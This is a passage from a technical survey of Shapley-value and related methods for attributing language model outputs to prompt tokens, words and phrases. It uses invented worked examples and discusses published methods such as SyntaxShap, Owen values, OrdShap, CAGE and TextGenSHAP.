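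Suppose we leave "capital" out of the prompt "The capital of France is", where the response is "Paris", and only "capital" and "centre" could fill the gap. The numbers here are invented. After "The", the model gives "centre" a probability of 0.10 and "capital" 0.04. The probability that it continues with "of France is" is 0.001 after "The centre" and 0.010 after "The capital". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.0001 for "centre" and 0.0004 for "capital". Dividing by their sum gives "centre" a probability of 0.2 and "capital" 0.8, given the words on both sides of the gap.

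If "Paris" has a probability of 0.5 after the original prompt and 0.1 after the version with "centre", the average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, and the score of "capital" is ln(0.5/0.42) = 0.17. If deleting "capital" lowers the probability of "Paris" to 0.05, the deletion score is ln(0.5/0.05) = 2.30. The averaged score is small because the rest of the prompt already makes "capital" easy to guess. The deletion score combines the effect of losing the word with the effect of the ungrammatical prompt "The of France is", and we can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

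The average always includes the original word, which puts a ceiling on the score:

$$A(w) \le -\ln P(w \mid a, \cdot, b).$$

The score for "capital" cannot exceed −ln 0.8 = 0.22, even if "centre" made "Paris" impossible. A predictable word therefore always gets a low score, however much the model relies on it.

A second application of Bayes's rule gives another reading of the same number:

$$A(w) = \ln \frac{P(w \mid a, \cdot, b, r)}{P(w \mid a, \cdot, b)}.$$

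The score compares the word's probability with and without the response. Including the response "Paris" raises the probability of "capital" from 0.80 to 0.95, and the logarithm of that ratio is again 0.17. A negative score means that the response makes the user's word less probable.

This is a leave-one-out score with a log-probability payoff, so it has the same problem with redundant words as other leave-one-out scores. Averaging makes the problem worse, because if a name occurs twice in a prompt, the model can often predict each copy from the other, and both may score close to zero.

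### Eight models and seven prompts

Shilpika and colleagues computed the score for eight small models, from GPT-2 with 137 million parameters to Qwen3 with 1.7 billion, on seven short prompts adapted from benchmarks. For each model and prompt, they fixed one response, either the greedy one, which takes the most probable token at every step, or the most frequent of 500 samples. They then measured the probability of that response after every altered prompt.

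Words that mark the format of a prompt, such as "Question", often scored high. "Passage" scored lower, and the models split it into two tokens, so the choice of players matters here too. In one case, a small Llama model answered a question about the launch of the Cassini space probe with "1997" followed by stray punctuation and a comment on grammar. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, and the model assigned a higher probability to "entence" in that position. Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence", or even with the nonsense word "Passentence", produced a tidier answer. Shilpika and colleagues infer that prompts in the passage format were unusual in the model's training data. This is plausible, but it rests on a single example, and the successful edit supports the score more than it supports this explanation.

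They also measured how uncertain each model was about a prompt token given its surroundings. Tokens with scores near zero were mostly easy to guess, as the ceiling on the score would suggest, but in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, many were hard to guess. Shilpika and colleagues take this as a sign of incomplete training, because tokens that are both unpredictable and irrelevant should be rare in a reasonable prompt. But ordinary prose has many of them. One of their own prompts describes a hiker who packed a tent, boots, a jacket and food before feeling "a sense of" something at the summit. Even a well-trained model couldn't predict "tent" with confidence from the surrounding words, and "tent" should have little effect on which word the model predicts after "a sense of".

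A score can also be near zero when the model's predictions change a lot, because it tracks only the probability of the token that the user wrote. At the question mark ending the Cassini question, the response greatly changed the Llama model's token probabilities, with a KL divergence of 12.15, and made "in" more probable than the question mark, but the score stayed close to zero.

As a further check, Shilpika and colleagues replaced each token with its most probable alternatives and had the models generate new responses. Replacing high-scoring tokens led to more varied responses and fewer exact repeats of the original. This confirms that the score tracks real changes in the models' behaviour, although both measurements rely on similar replacements.

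On six of the models, they compared the score with five other methods: two based on gradients, LIME (which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered prompts), occlusion (which masks one part at a time) and ReAGent. They report that their score was the best or close to it in most cases on four measures of faithfulness. Seven prompts are too few to rank methods, and the tests removed tokens by replacing them, much as the score's calculation does. They did not include a direct Shapley estimate over many coalitions in the comparison.

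The score has no settings to tune, but it requires one run of the model per vocabulary token for each prompt token. With a 30-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is about 3.8 million runs. Shilpika and colleagues used an A100, a data-centre processor, and had to restrict it to slower, repeatable arithmetic because rounding differences otherwise changed the log-probabilities between identical runs. They suggest that summing over only the most probable replacements would avoid much of the computation.

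### More than one missing word

Shapley values need prompts in which many words are absent at once. With $k$ absent tokens, the average becomes

$$P(r \mid x_S) = \sum_{w'_1} \cdots \sum_{w'_k} P(r \mid x_S, w'_1, \ldots, w'_k)\, P(w'_1, \ldots, w'_k \mid x_S).$$

Each of the $k$ sums runs over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, so there are $V^k$ terms. The sums can't be computed separately, because the effect of one replacement depends on the others. For example, "New" and "York" together mean something that neither means alone. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion possible combinations of replacements for two absent tokens and about $10^{47}$ for ten. Even in a 20-token prompt, the average Shapley coalition leaves out ten tokens.

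Kim and colleagues ignore any replacement with a probability below 0.00001, which helps when one token is missing. But even if only ten candidates remain for each of ten gaps, there are still ten billion combinations.

Sampling complete sets of replacements avoids the full sum, but the samples have to fit the text on both sides of every gap. A left-to-right model could generate the missing words in order and then weight each version by the probability of the words that follow, but most versions would get almost no weight. BERT uses the context on both sides, but it was trained on texts in which most words were visible. Kim and colleagues expected its replacements to get worse as more words went missing, and stopped their test once they had replaced 20% of the tokens.

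## Should the players be tokens, words or phrases?

The choice of players affects both the number of gaps in an altered prompt and the scores. Suppose a prompt mentions New York, and the payoff is 1 if the whole name is present and 0 otherwise. With words as players, "New" and "York" get 1/2 each. If the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "York" into "Y" and "ork", there are three players with equal roles, and each gets 1/3. The total for "York" rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the text and the model's behaviour are the same.

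The split also takes credit from other words. If the payoff requires "mayor" as well as "New York", the shares are:

| Players | "mayor" | "New" | "York" |
|---|---|---|---|
| mayor, New York | 1/2 | 1/2 for the whole name | |
| mayor, New, York | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| mayor, New, Y, ork | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

### Models with different tokenisers

Attribution methods usually use the model's own tokeniser. *More Than Words* (2021) gives as examples WordPiece for BERT and byte-pair encoding for GPT-2. If one model's tokeniser splits "York" and another's does not, a user who adds up the token scores might conclude that the first model relies more on "York", even if both respond to the name in the same way. Tokenisers tend to split rare words and names into more pieces than common words, so the error may not average out over many prompts.

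For a word to count as one player, its tokens have to enter and leave the prompt together. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) grouped tokens this way, so each Shapley score belonged to a whole word. Adding up separate token scores afterwards is not equivalent, because those scores were computed with each token as its own player.

Grouping tokens also avoids some strange inputs. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library for attribution, notes that a tokeniser can split "spending" into "sp" and "ending". Changing only "Palm" in a Florida city's name may also produce a name that no city there would have. The library therefore lets users choose words, phrases or whole sentences as players.

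Smaller pieces also require more computation, since each extra player doubles the number of coalitions. *The Query Channel* (2026) suggests that very small tokens may limit how well anyone can recover a faithful explanation from a given number of runs. This suggestion is based on an analogy with image explanations, where the size of the image regions corresponds to the size of the tokens.

### Fixed instructions and function words

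Researchers often keep the instruction and the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins, in every coalition. This limits the explanation to what the user wants to know, as in the last section, and prevents a chat model from continuing the user's text instead of answering it. It also reduces the number of players. In *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions*, Katar (2026) kept the instruction and punctuation fixed and treated the twelve words of each sentence as players. That left 4,096 coalitions per sentence, few enough to run them all.

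Fixing part of the prompt moves its credit to the remaining players. When an answer requires both the word "France" and an instruction to name a capital, each gets half the credit if both are players, but "France" gets all of it if the instruction is fixed. Scores are therefore hard to compare between studies that fix different parts, and they can show whether an instruction mattered only if it is a player.

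*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) also keeps function words such as "the" and "of" fixed. In its method, ConceptX, the players are content words that have an entry in ConceptNet, a large database of general knowledge. The payoff is the similarity between the model's whole response and a target text, usually the original response.

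One test compared ConceptX with TokenSHAP, which treats every token as a player, on 240 instructions that ended with "You are a woman." or "You are a man." and tended to bring out stereotypes. ConceptX ranked "woman" or "man" among the two most important words in over half of the cases, compared with under a tenth for TokenSHAP. Part of this gap would be expected even if ConceptX's explanations were no better, because ConceptX has fewer players to rank and leaves out the function words that TokenSHAP ranks alongside the gender word.

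The results were closer in a test on film reviews, where Amara and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring word and measured how much a separate classifier's sentiment estimate changed. For explanations of Mistral 7B, the average change was 0.253 with the best version of ConceptX and 0.236 with TokenSHAP. For Gemma 3 4B, TokenSHAP did better, with 0.333 against 0.297 for ConceptX. Amara and colleagues suggest that Gemma depends more on words like "not", which ConceptX cannot credit because it never removes them.

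Asking GPT-4o mini to name the decisive word produced a larger change, 0.417, than any version of either method did for either model. But choosing emotive words scores well on this test, and Mistral and Gemma may not have relied on those words.

### The Möbius transform

The New York examples follow from a general rule about interactions. An earlier section broke the "Paris" game into pieces, each of which pays out only when all the members of one group are present. The Möbius transform calculates these pieces from the table of payoffs. For a group $T$, the interaction is

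$$d_T = \sum_{U \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|U|}\, v(U),$$

where $|T|$ is the number of players in $T$. Game theorists call $d_T$ a Harsanyi dividend. For a pair, the formula takes the payoff with both players present, subtracts the payoff with each one alone, and adds back the payoff with neither. "Capital" and "France" therefore have an interaction of 0.60 − 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.56. For all three words, the formula gives 0.90 − (0.10 + 0.60 + 0.30) + (0.01 + 0.08 + 0.04) − 0.01 = 0.02.

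Adding up the interactions of all the groups inside a coalition gives back its payoff, $v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} d_T$, so the transform loses no information. As the first section showed, the Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its members:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{d_T}{|T|}.$$

Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, call this the classical interaction-weighted form. Applied to the "Paris" game, it gives:

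| Group | Interaction | A ("capital") | B ("Seine") | C ("France") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | | |
| B | 0.07 | | 0.070 | |
| C | 0.03 | | | 0.030 |
| A, B | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.010 | |
| A, C | 0.56 | 0.280 | | 0.280 |
| B, C | 0.19 | | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| A, B, C | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| **Sum** | **0.89** | **0.297** | **0.182** | **0.412** |

The Banzhaf value gives each member $d_T/2^{|T|-1}$, which is also half of a pair's interaction but only a quarter of a three-way one. The three members' shares of the 0.02 three-way interaction therefore add up to only 0.015, so the Banzhaf scores in the first section summed to 0.885 instead of 0.89.

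Katar measured how much interactions matter by running six language models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Mistral families on every coalition of words from each of 24 sentences that express a sentiment. Interactions among three or more words accounted for 14% to 27% of the variance in the payoff across coalitions. Single words and pairs explained the rest.

Katar also counted the independent patterns of interaction that connect one part of a sentence to another. He found fewer when he divided the players at a point in the sentence than when he listed them in a random order and divided the list. One would expect this if nearby words interact more than distant ones, and it supports grouping neighbours into phrases.

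Some interactions look like phrases. In an example from *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the words "laws", "of" and "motion" together add 0.41 to a model's score for the next token "acceleration". Other interactions look more like noise. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several models, the interactions that disappeared tended to involve more words, and their positive and negative effects largely cancelled out. These interactions were also less likely to appear in a different model. The Shapley value splits them among their words in the same way as the more reliable ones, and the final scores don't show how much of a word's credit came from each kind.

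### Why a phrase's score can differ from the sum of its words' scores

Suppose an interaction involves $k$ words from a phrase and $m$ other players. If the words are separate players, together they receive $k/(k+m)$ of the interaction. If the phrase is one player, it receives $1/(1+m)$. These shares are equal when $k=1$ or $m=0$. Otherwise, the words receive more as separate players than as one phrase.

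The interaction between "mayor", "New" and "York" has $k=2$ and $m=1$, so the name gets 2/3 of it as two players and 1/2 as one. By the same rule, merging "capital" and "France" in the first section changed their total only slightly, from 0.708 to 0.705, because it affected only their share of the small three-way interaction, which fell from 2/3 to 1/2.

Redundant words have a negative interaction, so a phrase that receives more of it gets a lower score. Suppose the payoff is 1 if the prompt contains either "New York" or "Manhattan". The interaction between "New" and "York" is 1, "Manhattan" alone brings 1, and the three-way interaction is −1 because either clue is enough. "New" and "York" get 1/6 each as separate players, or 1/3 in total, whereas "New York" gets 1/2 as a single player. Splitting a word into tokens can raise its total when it works together with the rest of the prompt, and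 lower its total when it repeats what the rest of the prompt already provides.

### Which phrases are natural units for a model?

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, look for a way to tell whether a group of words works as a unit inside a model. They use two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction takes effect only when all its words are present, as when "raining cats and dogs" means heavy rain. An OR interaction takes effect when any of its words is present, as when "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to make a review negative. They divide the model's output between the two kinds so that the total size of the interactions is as small as possible.

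They then define a new score for a phrase $P$,

$$\psi(P) = \sum_{T \supseteq P} \frac{|P|}{|T|}\bigl[I_{\text{and}}(T) + I_{\text{or}}(T)\bigr],$$

which counts only interactions that include the whole phrase. They prove that the gap between this score and the sum of the words' Shapley values comes from interactions that include some words of the phrase but not all of them. If every interaction in the "Paris" game is an AND interaction, "capital" and "France" have a joint score of 0.56 + ⅔(0.02) = 0.573. Their Shapley values add up to 0.708. The missing 0.135 comes from what "France" does alone and from what each of the two words does with "Seine" but without the other.

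This explains a different gap from the one in the New York examples. Zheng and colleagues introduce the problem as a conflict between the Shapley values that a phrase and its words receive when the players change, but their score for a phrase is not the Shapley value of a merged player. In the "mayor" game, the only interaction includes all of "New York", so there is no conflict under their theorem. Their score for the name and the sum of its words' shares are both 2/3, while a merged "New York" gets only 1/2.

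The score also depends on how one divides the output between AND and OR interactions. Suppose the payoff falls by 1 if "boring", "disappointing" or both are present. If this is described as a single OR interaction, the pair's score is −1. If only AND interactions are used, each word has an effect of −1 and the pair has an interaction of +1, so the pair's score is +1. The preference for small interactions selects the OR version, which is sensible here, but the payoffs alone don't determine even the sign of the score. Each word's Shapley value is −1/2 in both versions.

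Zheng and colleagues propose three measures of whether a phrase is a natural unit, each ranging from 0 to 1. $R$ compares the part of one word's Shapley value that comes from interactions including the whole phrase with the part that comes from interactions including only some of it. $R'$ makes the same comparison using the absolute sizes of the interactions, so positive and negative effects can't cancel. $Q$ applies the $R'$ calculation to the phrase as a whole.

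In the "Paris" game, again with only AND interactions, $Q$ is 0.81 for "capital" and "France", 0.34 for "Seine" and "France", and 0.07 for "capital" and "Seine". In the first pair, $R$ is 0.97 for "capital" but 0.70 for "France", which also interacts with "Seine". A high score shows that words act together in the model, whether or not they form a grammatical phrase.

The measures worked well in a test where the answer was known. Zheng and colleagues trained small networks on 20 functions whose interactions they had chosen. Groups that always appeared whole in those interactions scored about 0.94 on all three measures, while groups that appeared only in part scored 0.03 or less.

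They also fine-tuned BERT-large and LLaMA to classify film reviews, and selected ten words from each review as players. "Mesmerizing performances" had a $Q$ of 0.74 in BERT-large and 0.75 in LLaMA. "Rivaling blair", which cuts the name "Blair Witch" in half, had a $Q$ of 0.43 in BERT-large. The real phrase scored higher, as one would hope, but two examples are too few to establish how reliably $Q$ separates real phrases from arbitrary ones, and 0.43 is not especially low for a pair that should not be a unit.

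Computing time is also an obstacle, since the calculation needs the payoff of every coalition. When Zheng and colleagues applied the method to Go, they had professional Go players choose ten stones and treated the rest of the board as fixed. There are faster algorithms for finding interactions in long prompts, but they rely on further assumptions about which interactions are likely.

### Coalitions that follow a sentence's grammar

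Another approach keeps the words as players but restricts the coalitions they can form. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) does this with a dependency tree, a diagram that places each word in a sentence below the word it depends on. In "The capital of France is", the word "is" is at the top. "Capital" is directly below it, "The" and "of" are below "capital", and "France" is below "of".

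SyntaxShap only allows coalitions that contain every word above a certain level of this tree and any selection of words at that level. A word's score is the unweighted average of its marginal contributions when it joins the allowed coalitions at its own level or higher up. "Capital" joins two coalitions, the empty one and "is" alone. "France" joins six, compared with sixteen in an ordinary Shapley calculation. A variant called SyntaxShap-W also divides each score by the word's level, on the assumption that words near the top matter more.

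This rule greatly affects the credit words get for interactions. Suppose the payoff is 1 when both "capital" and "France" are present and 0 otherwise. "Capital" gets nothing, because SyntaxShap never tests it with "France" present. "France" gets 2/3, because "capital" is present in four of its six coalitions. The scores therefore add up to 2/3 of the payoff. When words at different levels interact, only the lowest words involved get credit.

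Amara and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not satisfy efficiency. It does satisfy linearity and the null-player axiom, and it satisfies symmetry for words at the same level. Efficiency fails because the method restricts the coalitions and weights them equally. Amara and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the fact that adding a word can lower a language model's output, but ordinary Shapley values satisfy efficiency for any table of payoffs, including one where added words lower the output.

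They tested the method on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with three sets of English sentences of up to 15 tokens: general statements (Generics), sentences from short stories (ROCStories), and pairs with and without a negation (Negation). For each sentence, they kept only the highest-scoring half of the words and measured how much probability the model's ten most likely next tokens lost (lower is better).

| Method | Mistral, Negation | Mistral, Generics | Mistral, ROCStories | GPT-2, Negation | GPT-2, Generics | GPT-2, ROCStories |
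|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.574 | 0.711 | 0.657 | 0.501 | 0.572 | 0.578 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.594 | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.239 | 0.257 | 0.253 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.684 | 0.786 | 0.723 | 0.251 | 0.283 | 0.284 |
| Partition explainer | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.667 | 0.462 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.350 | 0.357 |
| SyntaxShap-W | 0.449 | 0.674 | 0.637 | 0.259 | 0.429 | 0.414 |

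The two versions of SyntaxShap did best on Mistral. Leave-one-out and ordinary Shapley estimates did better than them on GPT-2, where they were among the best methods, but oddly did worse than random scores on Mistral. Something in the set-up, such as the removal rule, may have affected the two models differently. Until someone explains this, the Mistral results are weak evidence for using grammar.

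Amara and colleagues also examined 22 sentences where Mistral ignored a negation, such as continuing "A father is not a" with "father". SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in over 80% of these cases. They conclude that faithful explanations need not match human expectations. The ranking could also come from the method, because "not" is usually a direct dependent of the verb, and SyntaxShap tests it only in fragments with few other words.

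If a tokeniser cuts a word into pieces, SyntaxShap still treats the pieces as separate players, each with its own copy of the word's place in the tree. The method also depends on a correct parse, and Amara and colleagues recommend it only for fairly simple English sentences.

### Owen values

Guillermo Owen's 1977 version of the Shapley value handles groups without giving up efficiency. The user first divides the players into groups. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the calculation is then the same as for the Shapley value, but uses only the orders in which each group's members join one after another. Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze had earlier treated groups as separate games with no dealings between them. *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?* (2023) recounts that Owen instead assumed all the groups would eventually join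 together. His assumption suits a prompt because the model reads all of it at once.

In the "mayor" game, suppose "New", "Y" and "ork" form a group. "Mayor" joins either before or after the whole group, and it completes the payoff when it joins last, so it gets 1/2. The group's three tokens share the other half equally, with 1/6 each. When groups contain smaller groups, the result is called the Winter value. If "Y" and "ork" form a subgroup within "New York", "New" gets 1/4 and the two pieces of "York" get 1/8 each. "New" and "York" again have equal credit, however the tokeniser splits them.

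The Owen values within a group always add up to the Shapley value the group would receive as a single player. If the tokens of each word form a group, their total is therefore the word's Shapley value in a game between whole words. This makes Owen values a good choice for comparing models with different tokenisers when the scores of individual tokens are also needed. If the word totals are enough, using words as players gives them with less computation.

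Owen values keep efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom. Symmetry holds between players in the same group, and between whole groups that have the same effect, but it need not hold between players in different groups. For example, "mayor" and "New" are equally necessary for the payoff, but "mayor" gets 1/2 and "New" gets 1/6 when the three tokens of the name form one group. The user's choice of groups therefore affects the scores. If "mayor" and "New" form a group and "York" is on its own, "York" gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each.

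Grouping also reduces the number of coalitions, because at most one group is incomplete at a time. With twelve words in four phrases of three, an exact calculation needs 208 coalitions instead of 4,096. The altered texts should also be less broken, since most phrases are either complete or absent.

The groups can come from several sources. The SHAP library's Partition explainer, which scored the unicorn prompt earlier, uses a hierarchy of neighbouring tokens. Enouen and colleagues apply Owen and Winter values to the nested structure of long documents. *SCAR* (2025), a method for sharing credit among parts of a generated text, can use a constituency parse, which divides a sentence into phrases and those phrases into smaller ones. Groups from any of these sources may not match the interactions inside the model. In the "Paris" game, the strongest interaction is between "capital" and "France",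 but in a longer sentence the two words could easily fall in different phrases.

### Word order

A coalition is an unordered set of words, and the words in it keep their original places in the sentence. One can calculate scores for both "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog", which contain the same words. But the score of "dog" in the first sentence doesn't show how much of its effect comes from the word itself and how much from its place before the verb.

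*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) separates the importance of a player's content from the importance of its position by also rearranging the players. For each player and each position, it averages the player's marginal contribution over coalitions and over all orders that put the player in that position. The average of these scores over all positions measures the importance of the player's content. The slope of a straight line fitted to the scores measures the importance of its position, and it is positive if the player raises the output more when it comes later.

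Their toy example is a sequence of three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after the bag and nothing otherwise. Gloves count only in pairs of a left and a right, so these two are worthless in any order. In the original order, every coalition is worth zero, so every player's Shapley value is zero. In a random order, each hat has an even chance of coming after the bag, so it and the bag produce 1.5 together on average, which they split equally. Each hat gets a content score of 0.75, and the bag gets 2.25 from the three hats. The position score is 0.3 per place for a hat, which gains from coming later, and −0.9 for the bag.

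The two methods measure different things, though Hill and colleagues present this as a case where the Shapley value misses something. Zero is correct for the actual sequence, which is worth nothing. The content scores add up to 4.5, the average worth of the sequence over all orders. They come from the Sánchez-Bergantiños value, a game-theoretic rule that satisfies versions of efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the null-player axiom for ordered coalitions. Its version of efficiency requires the scores to add up to the average over all orders, so they don't explain the probability that a model gave after the prompt as written.

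This is a serious limitation for next-token prediction, because most rearrangements of a sentence are text that nobody would write, and moving the last word changes which word the prediction has to follow. A model predicts a noun after "living in a" but something else after "a living in", even though the words are the same. The method makes more sense for players that could plausibly appear in another order, such as sentences, retrieved documents or worked examples.

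Hill and colleagues used sentences as players in their test on language. They applied a DistilBERT classifier to film reviews and moved sentences towards the beginning or the end according to their position scores. The classifier's confidence hardly changed, which suggests that it barely used the order of the sentences. For models applied to hospital records, where the time of a medical test can matter as much as its result, the same procedure generally raised the predicted probability. Rearranging the records according to other methods' scores had no effect or made the prediction less confident, but those scores were not designed to indicate where an item should go.

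## How can a completion of many tokens be explained?

Most of the scores so far explain the probability of a single token, but an answer usually has many tokens. The most direct extension keeps the model's original answer fixed and measures its probability after each altered prompt. The alternative is to let the model write a new answer for every coalition and compare the texts.

### Scoring a fixed completion

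By the chain rule, the probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a completion $r$ of $T$ tokens and an altered prompt $x_S$,

$$\ln P(r \mid x_S) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(r_t \mid x_S, r_{<t}),$$

where $r_{<t}$ is the part of the completion before token $t$. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum as the quantity to share out among the prompt tokens.

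Because the Shapley value is linear in the payoff, a word's share of the sum is the sum of its shares for the separate tokens:

$$\phi_i\bigl(\ln P(r)\bigr) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \phi_i\bigl(\ln P(r_t \mid r_{<t})\bigr).$$

The result is a table with a row for each prompt word and a column for each output token. Each row adds up to that word's share for the whole completion, and each column adds up to the amount by which the full prompt raised that token's log-probability over the baseline. Computing the table takes no more runs of the model than attributing a single token, because, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out, one pass over a complete text gives the log-probabilities of all its tokens.

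Suppose the prompt is "The physicist who discovered radium was" and the completion is "Marie Curie", which we treat as two tokens. The only player is the clue "who discovered radium", and the numbers are invented.

| Output | Probability with the clue | Probability without it | Rise in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marie" | 0.80 | 0.01 | 4.38 |
| "Curie", after "Marie" | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
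| Both | 0.792 | 0.0095 | 4.42 |

The tokens' changes in the last column add up to the change for the whole name, but their changes in probability do not. The two tokens' probabilities rise by 0.79 and 0.04, a total of 0.83, while the probability of the whole name rises by 0.78. A probability payoff can therefore be used to explain the whole completion, but not to divide that explanation among its tokens.

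The clue gets almost no credit for "Curie" because the surname is easy to predict after "Marie". Yet the model would hardly ever have written "Curie" without the clue. If no other first name leads to "Curie", adding the clue raises the chance that the second token is "Curie" from 0.0095 to 0.792, an increase of 4.42 on the log scale. Nearly all of that increase appears in the table's column for "Marie". The clue's total for the name is still right, but reading one column alone can be misleading.

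This matters more in long answers. Chat models often restate the question, as in "The physicist who discovered radium was Marie Curie." If we remove the clue from the prompt but keep that answer fixed, the model can still use "radium" in the answer to predict "Marie". The clue then gets credit for "radium" but little for "Marie". Similarly, the last line of a long calculation may follow so plainly from the previous line that the prompt gets almost no credit for the final number.

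The sum also gives style as much weight as content. An instruction to write formally might raise the log-probability of each of 200 tokens by 0.05. Its total would be 10, more than twice the clue's 4.42, even if it had no effect on which physicist the model named. Someone who cares only about the name can add up just the columns for the name.

The chain rule still holds when the removal rule averages over replacements for a missing word, as in the score of Shilpika and colleagues, but the weights of the replacements change from one output token to the next. Two sections ago, "capital" had a probability of 0.80 of filling the gap in "The … of France is", and 0.95 once the response "Paris" was known. The average for any token after "Paris" has to use 0.95, so the maximum score of "capital" falls from 0.22 for "Paris" to 0.05 for the next token.

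### Credit that passes through earlier output

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that most methods for explaining generated text add up the prompt's direct effects on the chosen output tokens but ignore its indirect effects through earlier output. Their method, CAGE, includes these indirect effects by passing the credit assigned to earlier output back to the prompt. CAGE isn't a Shapley method, but it can start from any scores that rate both the prompt and the earlier output.

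For each output token, CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the others to sum to one. Suppose the clue gets 90% of the credit for "Marie" and "physicist" gets 10%, while "Marie" gets 90% of the credit for "Curie" and the clue gets 10%. CAGE then splits the 90% that "Marie" got for "Curie" between the clue and "physicist" in the same proportions as the credit for "Marie". This gives the clue 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.91 of the credit for "Curie", and "physicist" the remaining 0.09.

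For longer texts, let $A$ be the matrix of these direct shares. The entries of $A^2$ cover routes with one token in between, those of $A^3$ routes with two, and so on. Adding all the routes gives

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum ends after finitely many terms because every step leads to an earlier token. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes a similar method, FlashTrace, which follows credit through the intermediate tokens for a limited number of steps.

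Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with plain addition on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models, using sentences as the units. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic word problems and measured the proportion of the original sentences that received a reasonable share of the credit, defined as between half and one and a half times an equal share. When the starting scores came from removing one sentence at a time, CAGE raised this proportion from 0.24 to 0.42 for the smaller Llama model. Across all models and five kinds of starting score, the average improvement was 40%, though gradient-based scores sometimes did not improve. In a second test, they deleted the highest-scoring sentences first and tracked the probability of the original output. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the main results, usually by a moderate amount.

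These results support the idea that credit should pass through earlier output. But the shares are not parts of a change in probability, because the rescaling discards the size of each effect. An output token that the model would have written after almost any prompt still passes on a full unit of credit. Setting negative scores to zero also hides any word that made the output less likely. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative scores would otherwise flip sign and cancel as they moved through the graph, and they report that the explanations got much worse without this step.

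### Writing a new answer for every coalition

If the model generates a new answer for each altered prompt, the clue's effect on "Marie" automatically carries over to "Curie". Enouen and colleagues, who also criticise token-by-token explanations, take this approach in TextGenSHAP.

Generating a new answer for each coalition takes more computation than scoring a fixed one. A fixed answer of 200 tokens needs one pass per coalition, whereas a new one needs 200 successive steps. Generating new answers also requires a payoff that turns texts into numbers. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the text does not change in proportion to the probabilities. Removing a word might lower the probability of "Marie" from 0.80 to 0.45 without changing the answer, because "Marie" is still the top choice. A far smaller change in probability could switch the first token of a sentence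 from "The" to "It" and alter every word that follows.

TextGenSHAP treats the possible answers like candidates in an election and the parts of the input like voters. A part's score for an answer $y$ is its average contribution to the probability of $y$, counting only the rises:

$$\psi_i(y) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\max\bigl(0,\; P(y \mid x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - P(y \mid x_S)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $S$ is the set of parts that come before $i$ in the random order $\pi$. Under greedy decoding every probability is 0 or 1, so the score is the share of orders in which adding the part switches the output to $y$. Game theorists similarly measure a voter's power by how often that voter turns a losing side into a winning one. Unlike an extra supporter in an ordinary election, who never makes a candidate lose, an extra sentence in a prompt can easily switch the output away from $y$.

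Ignoring decreases in probability changes the sum of the scores. In the invented "Paris" game, the full prompt raises the probability of the rival answer "Rouen" from 0.001 to 0.020.

| Word | Ordinary Shapley value for "Rouen" | Rises only |
|---|---|---|
| "capital" | −0.034 | 0.001 |
| "Seine" | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| "France" | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| **Sum** | **0.019** | **0.054** |

The scores in the last column add up to almost three times the net rise, because they leave out the falls that "capital" causes. In general, the sum is always at least as large as the net change. A user who sees only these scores would also miss that "capital" is strong evidence against "Rouen".

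When a word such as "capital" lowers the probability of "Rouen", the fall reappears as a rise for other answers. Adding one word's scores over all possible answers therefore gives the average total variation distance, which is the lowest chance of a changed output that any coupling allows. For "France", the scores of 0.412 for "Paris" and 0.021 for "Rouen" add up to 0.433, the value found in the earlier section. The full set of scores is thus a reasonable measure of how much a part of the input influences the answer, even though the scores for a single answer do not split its probability among the parts of the input.

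Enouen and colleagues report that the method cuts the time for token-level explanations from hours to minutes, and for document-level explanations to seconds. Part of the saving comes from reusing answers. Many coalitions lead to the same answer, so the model can check a stored one in a single pass instead of generating it again token by token, much as in speculative decoding. In their question-answering experiments, the scores located the important words and sentences in long inputs. Using the scores to choose which retrieved passages to keep also improved both the selection and the final answers. This improvement shows that the scores help find useful passages, but not that they measure each passage's influence correctly.

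### Comparing texts by similarity

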